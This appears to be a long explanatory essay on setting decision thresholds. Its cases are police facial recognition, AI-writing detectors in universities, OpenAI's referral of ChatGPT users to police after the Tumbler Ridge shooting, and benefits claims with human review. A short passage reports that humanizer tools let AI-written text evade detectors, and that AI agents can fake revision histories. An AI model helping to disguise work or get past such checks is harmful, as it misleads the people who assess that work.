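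The judgment gives police little guidance on how many errors are acceptable. A policy can be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions and still set a threshold that produces too many false matches. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology, and William Page notes on the legal blog Inforrm that they also didn't consider whether using it was necessary. He adds that Thompson intends to appeal.

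New legislation may address the question more directly. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute covering facial recognition and similar technologies, with an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Under the plans announced in November 2026, forces could use only technology that has passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A code of practice would set common rules, and the new body could ask a court to stop a force that broke them.

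The plans leave open who will choose the threshold, and therefore who will decide how to weigh false matches against missed ones. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the proposals but asked who would determine whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. A bias test is valid only for the threshold and kind of picture used in it. Unless the law ties approval to both, a force could use software that passed at one threshold and then lower the threshold to get more leads.

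## AI-writing detectors and the balance of probabilities in universities

Universities are supposed to treat a score from an AI-writing detector as a lead, much as British police are supposed to treat a face match. When a university accuses a student of submitting AI-written work, it usually has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. The score comes from a vendor, often Turnitin, which has more than 16,000 customers.

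### How Turnitin's detector produces a score

Language models choose probable words more consistently than people do, and Turnitin trained its software to recognise the patterns this leaves. Turnitin (2024) described the method in a white paper on an earlier version of the software. The software gives a window of five to ten sentences a score between 0 and 1, then moves the window forward one sentence at a time until the end of the essay. It then takes a weighted average of the scores of the windows that contain each sentence, and labels the sentence as AI-written if the average is above a set threshold. The lecturer sees the percentage of sentences with that label. Turnitin changed the model's design in October 2026 but still calculates the percentage this way.

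A score of 84% means that the software labelled 84% of the sentences as AI-written, not that there is an 84% chance the student cheated. Universities can easily confuse the two. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, quote a college that investigates any paper scoring 25% or more. That rule sets a minimum amount of suspect text without measuring how strong the evidence is.

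Turnitin aims to flag fewer than 1% of fully human documents, counting a document as flagged if it scores above 20%. It will miss some AI text as a result, and says "We're comfortable with that". For example, it says a document that scores 50% could be 65% AI-written. That 15-point gap is the text missed within one document, not the share of AI-written essays missed. According to its white paper, the 2024 version missed about 9% of documents containing AI text, and 22% of AI-written ones that a paraphrasing tool had reworded. It wrongly flagged 0.51% of 719,877 student papers from before 2019, or about 3,700.

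False positives are more common among low scores. Since July 2024, lecturers have seen an asterisk instead of a number for scores between 1% and 19%, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*.

### What a flag proves

Suppose a detector misses 15% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The table shows what it would do with 10,000 essays from each of two groups of students.

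| | 10% of essays AI-written | 2% of essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 200 |
| Guilty students flagged | 850 | 170 |
| Innocent students flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 63% |

The same detector gives stronger proof in the first group than in the second. In the first, the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written is about what the average judge requires for proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the second, more than a third of the flagged students are innocent. A flag is still more likely to be right than wrong in both groups, and that would change only if fewer than about 1.2% of essays were AI-written.

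A score can meet the balance of probabilities even though nobody knows how many students use AI, because a university needs only a minimum figure. Bassett and colleagues go too far in arguing that this uncertainty means a score can never meet the standard. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 9.8% of British university submissions scored above 80% between October 2025 and April 2026. If the detector wrongly flags at most 1% of honest essays, false flags make up at most 1% of all submissions, so at least about 90% of those high scores must be right. In mid-2023, according to Turnitin, only 3.3% of English-language submissions scored that high, so the same reasoning guaranteed only that about 70% were right.

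This calculation depends on the 1% figure, which comes from old essays. Bassett and colleagues doubt that it applies to students who now read AI-written text every day and may pick up its habits. If the true rate were 5%, about half of the high British scores could be wrong. A national average is also of little use for a course on which hardly anyone uses AI.

Even a correct flag doesn't prove misconduct. As CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* points out, the student may have disclosed the use of AI.

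The civil standard may also be too low, because a wrongful finding may be worse than a missed cheat. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* reports that more than half of the 22 accused students in a study had experienced extremely severe anxiety. The sample is small and may not be typical, but a student can also lose a degree through a wrongful finding. If a wrongful finding is ten times as bad as missing a cheat, Kaplan's rule puts the threshold at 91%, and a flag alone falls just short of that even in the first group. The civil standard is easier to defend when the penalty is a warning or a chance to resubmit.

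### Independent tests

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions first decide what error rate they can tolerate and then compare detectors against that limit. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram met a 0.5% limit on false positives without losing accuracy. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram and two other commercial detectors on 495 passages written before ChatGPT existed. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Finding no errors in 495 passages is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. All three detectors caught nearly all plain AI text but did much worse when a model had samples of someone's writing to imitate.

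Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 study of people writing in a second language. In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Do recounts that seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61% of 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) links the errors to predictable wording. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays, so using AI made the essays more likely to pass as human-written.

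Some newer detectors don't seem to have this problem. In Turnitin's 2024 tests, the false positive rate was 0.86% for English learners and 0.87% for native speakers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT's release, and they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants.

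Other detectors are still unusable. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After a professional editor corrected the English, one detector's rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%. A non-native student's risk of being wrongly flagged therefore depends heavily on which detector the university uses. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports anecdotal evidence that detectors and people may also mistake autistic students' style for AI.

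Student writing that AI has polished is harder to judge. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rework 306 abstracts of research articles from 2013 to 2015. They then ran the results through a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 0% | 0% |
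| Originals polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstracts written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All the AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries more risk than deliberate evasion. But they told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human. That goes beyond correcting grammar, and many universities would forbid it. The 64% is a false positive rate only where the rules allow such rewriting.

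Humanizers are an example of people adapting to a threshold, and they also make each flag less reliable. If all 1,000 AI-written essays in the first group had gone through a humanizer and the detector caught only 4% of them, it would flag 40 guilty students and the same 90 innocent ones, so only 31% of flags would be correct. Turnitin's willingness to miss some AI text protects innocent students only while the detector catches most of the guilty. Karr and colleagues didn't test Turnitin's software, which added detection of humanizers in August 2025.

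Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a small test in which Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University, submitted 81 essays to Turnitin. Turnitin flagged none of the essays written entirely by humans. It often overstated the amount of AI text in essays that contained a little, and consistently understated it in essays that contained a lot. A university that bases its penalties on Turnitin's percentage would therefore tend to be too harsh on light users of AI and too lenient on heavy ones.

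### What the rules require

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles student complaints in England and Wales. Its *Casework note*, issued in July 2025, puts the burden of proof on the university, so the student doesn't have to disprove the accusation. The university must decide on the balance of probabilities, give the student all the evidence, including any detector report, and weigh that report against other information. It should also consider whether assumptions about AI use could be biased against a disabled student or one whose first language isn't English.

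The OIA published six case summaries with the note. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* described them as a rebuke to universities that had relied too heavily on software. But in one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a student told examiners that AI had helped to write a dissertation, but had not declared this on the submission form. The OIA found that student's complaint not justified.

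The University of Adelaide's guidance to staff, *Determining The Outcome*, calls a Turnitin report "automated and impartial" and ranks it above evidence that requires a subjective judgement. That ranking makes sense for Turnitin's older plagiarism reports, which identify the matching source so that anyone can compare the two texts, but an AI report has no source to check. Turnitin says that its AI predictions may not always be explainable and should not be the sole basis for action.

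### The Australian Catholic University

In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported for the Australian broadcaster ABC on a university's large-scale use of Turnitin's detector. According to internal documents, the Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said that ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

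These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI, ACU can have confirmed at most ten breaches of other kinds. If half of all confirmed breaches involved AI, there were at most about 20 in total. With 25 referrals dismissed, at least 55 were neither confirmed nor dismissed. Either the documents overstate the share related to AI, as ACU's objection suggests, or more than half of the referrals ended in some other way or were still open.

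ACU won't say how many students it wrongly accused, and nobody outside the university can work it out. A quarter of 6,000 cases would be 1,500 dismissals, but ACU disputes the total. Some cases may also have been dismissed only because the evidence was too weak, and some students found guilty may have been innocent.

Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin had scored at 84%, asked for further evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

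ACU's integrity officers asked students for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, a practice Broadley says has ended. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. During that time her transcript showed "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. Because she had no result until she was cleared, in practice she carried the burden of proof, regardless of the formal rules.

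A student who wrote an essay in one sitting may have no drafts to show, so missing drafts have never been strong evidence of guilt. Bassett and colleagues argue that a university shouldn't count their absence against her. They also note that AI agents can now produce a convincing revision history. Drafts are therefore weaker evidence of honesty than they used to be.

ACU's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025), a notice to staff, set 17 March 2025 as the start of a trial without the detector. Bergin reports that ACU, which had known of problems for more than a year, then abandoned the detector as ineffective. Students continued to complain of false accusations. One posted in September 2025 that they had apparently used AI "to create someone's heart rate".

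Suspicion without a detector can be even less reliable. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge essays, about half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the staff thought were probably AI-written, 68% were ones GPTZero had classified that way. At that level of skill, if 10% of essays were AI-written, about four in five suspicions would be wrong. Lecturers who know their students may do better, and Bassett and colleagues cite research in which people who often write with AI were very good at recognising AI-written text.

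### One clue among several

Defenders of detectors mostly agree that a score shouldn't decide a case. Atamhenwan would treat a score above 60% as a key indicator and weigh it alongside the university's policies and how open the student has been. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says critics often wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation, and that many of their complaints are really about poor free tools.

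The usual next step is a viva, an oral examination on the essay. In the second group, 170 of the 268 flagged students are guilty. If 80% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent can't explain their work, the university would have grounds for a finding against 136 guilty students and about 20 innocent ones, so 87% of its findings would be right, compared with 63% of the flags.

As with a face match, a different kind of evidence helps more than a second look at the same features. A viva adds much more than a second detector. It also adds much more than a lecturer checking for stock phrases and tidy lists after seeing the score, since the score may already reflect them.

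A viva can also go wrong. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, reports that the only question one student faced at a hearing was whether there was any reason their writing "might have come up as AI generated". No student can answer that when even the detector's vendor can't always explain a prediction. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

Delay can also lead to more wrong findings. In the example, if the university waited so long that half of the innocent students could no longer explain their essays, it would find against 49 innocent students instead of 20, and only 74% of its findings of misconduct would be right. In a case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student received a mark of zero after a Turnitin flag and a poor viva. The student said that a long delay had affected their memory of the work, and that they had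 thought Grammarly, a writing aid, was allowed because English wasn't their first language. The OIA found the student's complaint justified.

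## OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police

When OpenAI considers reporting a user of its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the police, it must judge the risk of a crime that has not happened and may never happen. A university that accuses a student of cheating has an easier judgment to make, because the essay already exists and either the student or a machine wrote it.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but OpenAI's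 leaders overruled them. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Under OpenAI's revised criteria, a conversation can justify a referral even if the user never mentions a target, method or time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account if it found it today.

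Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that the revision had been made "several months ago". At least some of the loosening therefore came before the attack, yet OpenAI did not report the account it had already banned. A deployer that lowers a threshold should review cases that fell just short of the old one.

### Why a ban needs less evidence than a police report

OpenAI decided whether to ban an account and whether to report its user to the police, and it set a higher bar for reporting. The two decisions rested partly on different claims. Reviewers can ban a user if her messages show that she broke the rules, but to report her they have to predict what she will do.

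Even if the decisions to ban a user and to report him both depended only on the probability of an attack, Kaplan's rule would set a different threshold for each, because a mistaken report does more harm than a mistaken ban. A crime novelist who wrongly loses his account can appeal or use another chatbot. If OpenAI wrongly reports him to the police, he may face a search or an arrest. The table uses invented figures, in which an attack does 10,000 units of harm.

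| Action | Harm to a harmless user | Attacks it prevents | Average harm avoided if the user is an attacker | Act when the probability of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Police report | 100 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Police report, if police stopped every attack | 100 | All | 10,000 | 1% |

With the figures in the first two rows, OpenAI should ban a user who has a 3% chance of attacking someone but should not report her. The last row shows that a police report doesn't always need a higher threshold than a ban. A wrongful report still does a hundred times as much harm there as a wrongful ban, but a correct report also does a hundred times as much good as a correct ban. Anyone who defends a high threshold for referrals therefore has to consider how often the police would prevent an attack, and nobody knows whether they would have prevented this one.

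OpenAI's published policies reflect this difference between banning a user and reporting one to the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban, OpenAI said it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes bans as the usual response to violent misuse and reserves police referrals for an "imminent and credible risk". But it drops the "may" and states that OpenAI notifies the police in such cases.

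### Rare attackers among 100 million users

Any system that looks for future attackers has to find very few people among a great many. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier, software that sorts conversations into dangerous and harmless, flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones.

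| Share of harmless users wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,111 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 0.001% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 0.0001% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 1.1 |

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what Turnitin promises universities, only about one alert in 1,100 is right because the base rate is so low. An alert is therefore too weak as evidence to justify even a ban under the thresholds in the previous table. For an alert to be more likely right than wrong, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one in 1.1 million harmless users.

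A massacre may be more than 1,111 times as bad as an unnecessary visit from the police, but the police will not prevent every attack reported to them. If they prevented one in ten, there would be about 11,000 unnecessary visits for each attack prevented. They also couldn't investigate 100,000 reports as carefully as 100, so the share of attacks they prevented would probably fall. As with cancer referrals, lowering the threshold changes the harms that people weigh when they set it.

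Alarming conversations are far more common than attacks. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Those users are a danger to themselves rather than to others, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer such cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. But the figure gives an idea of how many people confide dark thoughts to a chatbot each week.

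Trained staff at OpenAI read flagged conversations before the company reports anyone to the police, and they pass the more serious cases on for deeper investigation. The account in Tumbler Ridge had already been through human review, so the probability that its owner was dangerous was surely much higher than for an average alert. The low base rate is a good reason not to report every alert, but a much weaker defence of not reporting this account.

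### How likely and how soon

"Credible" and "imminent" are separate conditions, one about how likely the harm is and the other about how soon it would happen. A 2% chance that someone will attack a school tomorrow is an unlikely but imminent threat, while a 60% chance of an attack some time in the next year is a likely threat that may not be imminent. If a company only reports imminent threats, no amount of evidence that the second attack will happen is enough, because imminence is about the kind of threat, not how well it is proven.

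Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so even someone who knew for certain in June that Van Rootselaar would attack a school the following February could have truthfully said that the attack was not imminent.

A probability of future harm also means little without a time period. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of attacking someone in any given month. If that risk stays constant, the chance over a year is about 11%. Under the invented 9% threshold for a police report, OpenAI should report this user if it looks a year ahead but not if it looks a month ahead.

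A company can wait for better evidence if an attack is months away, and the user may change her mind, but if the attack is hours away the company may not get another chance to report it. Waiting makes sense only if somebody keeps watching the user, and OpenAI largely gave that up when it closed Van Rootselaar's account. After a ban, a company may never see a threat become imminent. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. According to O'Leary, OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

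The revised criteria require less evidence of a threat, but the threat must still be imminent. O'Leary wrote that they cover cases where "there may be potential risk of imminent violence" even if the user has not stated a target, means or timing. Under these criteria, reporting the account in June, nearly eight months before the attack, would have required reviewers either to believe wrongly that violence was close or to interpret "imminent" very loosely.

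### Proof of future harm

Courts also have to decide how much proof to require of something that hasn't happened, as in *Addington*, where Texas wanted to confine a man partly because of what he might do. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) finds that the standard of proof for criminal sanctions meant to prevent reoffending is still unsettled in various legal systems.

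Jellema starts from Kaplan's formula. A false positive here means sanctioning someone who would not have offended, and a false negative means leaving alone someone who then commits a crime. Some writers favor a low standard because they think false negatives are worse. If they were ten times as bad as false positives, which reverses Blackstone's ratio, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9%.

The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, whom Jellema cites, defines risk as the probability that a particular type of harm will occur within a specific period if nobody intervenes. The last condition makes a threshold very hard to test. If police visit a user and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the user may never have intended one. A user whom OpenAI wrongly reports can't prove that he would have remained harmless, whereas an attack by someone it failed to report may be on the news.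 A company will therefore learn about its false negatives more easily than its false positives, and public pressure is likely to lead it to lower its threshold.

Some legal systems also set a standard for how sure a court must be of the probability itself. A reviewer might put the chance of an attack at 10% because one in ten similar users went on to attack someone, or because she has no idea whether it is 1% or 19%. Kaplan's rule treats both estimates alike if she has to decide at once. But further inquiry is more valuable in the second case, so if there is time, she should investigate before deciding.

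Reports of child abuse material avoid most of these difficulties because a reviewer can usually judge an image by looking at it, whereas reporting possible violence requires predicting what a user will do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. This high number does not indicate how many users a company should report for possible violence.

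### The duty to warn after Tarasoff

The American law closest to OpenAI's decision comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at a university hospital told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person if the therapist concludes, or should have concluded by the standards of the profession, that a patient is a serious danger to that person.

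The judges recognised that patients carry out few of the threats they make in therapy, but thought it reasonable to accept some unnecessary warnings in order to save lives. Kaplan's rule involves the same comparison of errors. The judges did not state a percentage, and they asked whether the danger was serious rather than whether it was imminent.

People affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting now want American courts to apply a similar duty to OpenAI. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026) counts seven suits by families in April 2026, thirty more in September and one by the government of British Columbia later that month, all in a federal court in California. The province alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI's leaders refused. It also argues that OpenAI publicly took on the task of detecting and referring threats, then did it carelessly.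 No court has ruled on these claims yet, and Sharma notes that the *Tarasoff* duty has never been applied to an AI company.

In a motion that became public in December 2026, OpenAI denied that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company also accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help OpenAI answer the claim that its chatbot assisted her. They may weaken its defence on the duty to warn, since reviewers could have considered any refusals before the ban as evidence.

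The comparison with a therapist has limits. A therapist knows the patient, has training in assessing danger and, in a case like *Tarasoff*, can identify the person at risk. An automated system that scans millions of strangers has none of these advantages. But once a dozen employees had read one user's messages and some had recommended a referral, OpenAI's position was closer to a therapist's. A court could impose a duty at that point without requiring the company to report everyone its software flags.

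OpenAI wanted to keep the conversations sealed, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley allowed only narrow redactions in the complaints and briefs that quote them. The public will therefore be able to compare some of what reviewers may have seen with the threshold they applied. OpenAI makes a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, contending that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

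### Whether to lower the threshold

Some of OpenAI's staff had wanted to call the police before eight people died, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised that the company didn't. A report also doesn't convict anyone; it lets the police check whether a user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before, which a chatbot company can't do. If the police only make a few discreet enquiries, a false positive does little harm and the threshold should be low.

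In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist accepts that reporting this account would have been better in hindsight, but thinks a lower standard would be a mistake. Users could face police investigations "or worse" over things they wrote in private, and companies would have a reason to watch them more closely. He adds that the same duty would presumably extend to email, text messages and documents in online storage, and so to nearly everything people write. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He thinks the law should require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make each year. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

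Geist's point about the reach of such a duty is persuasive, and Kaplan's rule adds another reason for caution. If courts made a company pay for every attack it failed to report but never for reporting someone harmless, a false positive would cost the company almost nothing. Its own best threshold would then be close to zero, however much its reports harmed users. People who fear a police visit might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and so miss its advice to get help. Publishing standards wouldn't settle where the threshold should be, though. Under OpenAI's old criteria, a company could have followed a published process perfectly and still not reported Van Rootselaar.

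The harm done by a mistaken report depends on how the police respond. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI supplied only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The report may have prevented a murder or led to the jailing of a harmless man. If wrongful reports typically did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 9% to 50%.

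OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about one for every 4 million of the 800 million weekly users it had a year earlier. The company says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But, as Rijo points out, it has not disclosed how many led to arrests or charges, or given an earlier figure for comparison. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new criteria have increased the number of referrals or how often they are right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing particular figures.

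### Canada's proposed law

When Altman apologised in April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they found, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI's voluntary commitments did not go far enough. In June the government introduced Bill C-34. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and create crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

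Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details. For violence, those details would have to include how likely an attack must be, and over what period, before a company must report a user, and whether a company that bans a dangerous user must also report them to the police. A duty to act responsibly doesn't specify any of these details, so a company could meet it with a very high threshold or a very low one.

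## How a deployer can turn a cost ratio into a tested threshold

When the law doesn't set a threshold, a deployer has to choose one. It can do so in seven steps: name the action, list who bears each error, set the cost ratio, check the model's calibration, choose the threshold, test it and monitor it. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and has a model that estimates *p*, the probability that a claim is invalid. All the figures for this office are invented.

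### From an action to a threshold

The office first has to decide what will happen to a claim with a high score. Asking for another payslip does an honest claimant much less harm than stopping her money, so each action needs its own threshold. If the action is denial, a false positive is the denial of a valid claim. The claimant bears most of the harm and may miss her rent, while the office bears little more than the cost of any appeal. A false negative is the approval of an invalid claim, and the office and taxpayers bear that loss.

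Suppose the office decides that a wrong denial does 9 units of harm and a wrong approval does 1. Kaplan's rule sets the threshold at 9/(9 + 1), so the office should deny a claim when *p* is 0.9 or more. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the same principle for machine learning, but software doesn't apply it automatically. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a popular programming library, its default cut-off of 0.5 is most likely not the best one for a given task.

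Before relying on 0.9, the office has to check that *p* is calibrated. Its old files are a poor guide, because staff mostly investigated claims that already looked suspicious, and a claimant who didn't appeal against a wrong denial is recorded as having made an invalid claim. Investigators therefore need to examine a random sample of claims in full, whatever their scores. The sample has to be large. If they examine 200 claims that scored about 0.9 and find 180 invalid, the true share could be from about 86% to 94%. At 86%, denying a claim does 1.26 units of expected harm and approving it only 0.86.

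Suppose the model passes this check and a month's claims fall into five groups.

| Probability that the claim is invalid | Claims | Invalid | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8,000 | 160 | 7,840 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 0.70 | 600 | 420 | 180 |
| 0.92 | 200 | 184 | 16 |
| 0.98 | 200 | 196 | 4 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the office denies the last two groups. It wrongly denies 20 claims and wrongly approves 880, for a total harm of 20 × 9 + 880, or 1,060 units. If it had kept the software's default of 0.5, it would also have denied the group at 0.70. The harm would then have been 2,260 units, because 200 people with valid claims would have lost their money.

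### Passing doubtful claims to a person

The office can also abstain and send a claim to a human reviewer. This is called the reject option because the system rejects the case as too uncertain to decide. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on this choice to work C. K. Chow published in 1970.

Suppose a review costs 0.5 units and reviewers are always right. Approving a claim has an expected cost of *p*, denying it costs 9(1 − *p*), and reviewing it costs 0.5. Approval has the lowest expected cost when *p* is below 0.5. Denial has the lowest when 9(1 − *p*) is below 0.5, so when *p* is above about 0.944. The office should review claims with *p* between those two values.

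The review option therefore changes how the office treats claims on both sides of the old threshold. It now reviews claims at 0.70, which it used to approve because denying them was worse, and claims at 0.92, which it used to deny. Review is most valuable at 0.9, where approving and denying both have an expected cost of 0.9 units, so a review that cost more than that would never be worthwhile.

These cut-offs depend on good probabilities, though not exact ones. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the cut-off a probability falls on. The office has to know whether *p* is above 0.944, but it makes no difference whether *p* is 0.95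 or 0.99.

A claim can also be too unusual for the model to score reliably. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. If the training data included no claims from foster carers, the model may give a foster carer's claim a confident but meaningless score. The cost rule won't catch this, so the office needs a separate check that sends unfamiliar claims to a reviewer whatever their scores.

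### Reviewers who make mistakes or follow the machine

Real reviewers make mistakes. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add the expected harm of those mistakes to the price of a review. If reviewers wrongly decide 10% of both valid and invalid claims, a review costs

0.5 + 0.1 × [9(1 − *p*) + *p*] = 1.4 − 0.8*p*

Approval is now cheapest up to about 0.78, and denial is cheapest from about 0.93, so the range worth reviewing is a third as wide as before. If reviewers were wrong more than about 22% of the time, no claim would be worth reviewing.

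Reviewers may also defer to the model. If a reviewer denies a claim scored 0.70 because they assume the computer must have found something, the expected harm is 0.5 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.2 units, compared with 0.7 for approving the claim without review. If reviewers did this with more than about 7% of the claims at 0.70 and decided the rest perfectly, the office would do less expected harm by approving the whole group without review.

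| Policy | Valid claims denied | Invalid claims approved | Claims reviewed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny from 0.9, no review | 20 | 880 | 0 | 1,060 |
| Review from 0.5 to 0.944, reviewers always right | 4 | 460 | 800 | 896 |
| Same range, reviewers wrong 10% of the time | 24 | 520 | 800 | 1,133 |
| Same range, reviewers deny every claim they see | 200 | 460 | 800 | 2,660 |
| Review from 0.78 to 0.93, reviewers wrong 10% of the time | 6 | 898 | 200 | 1,049 |

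If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the original range does more harm than having no review. Singh and colleagues derive a break-even price for review by dividing the harm it prevents by the number of cases reviewed. For the original range, that price is about 0.7 units if reviewers are always right. If they are wrong 10% of the time, it falls to 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 the office pays.

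The office therefore has to measure how its reviewers perform before it sets the range. It can slip claims whose answers it already knows into their work, including valid claims with high scores, and see how many the reviewers deny. It can also ask reviewers to record their own view of a claim before they see its score.

### What a test can show

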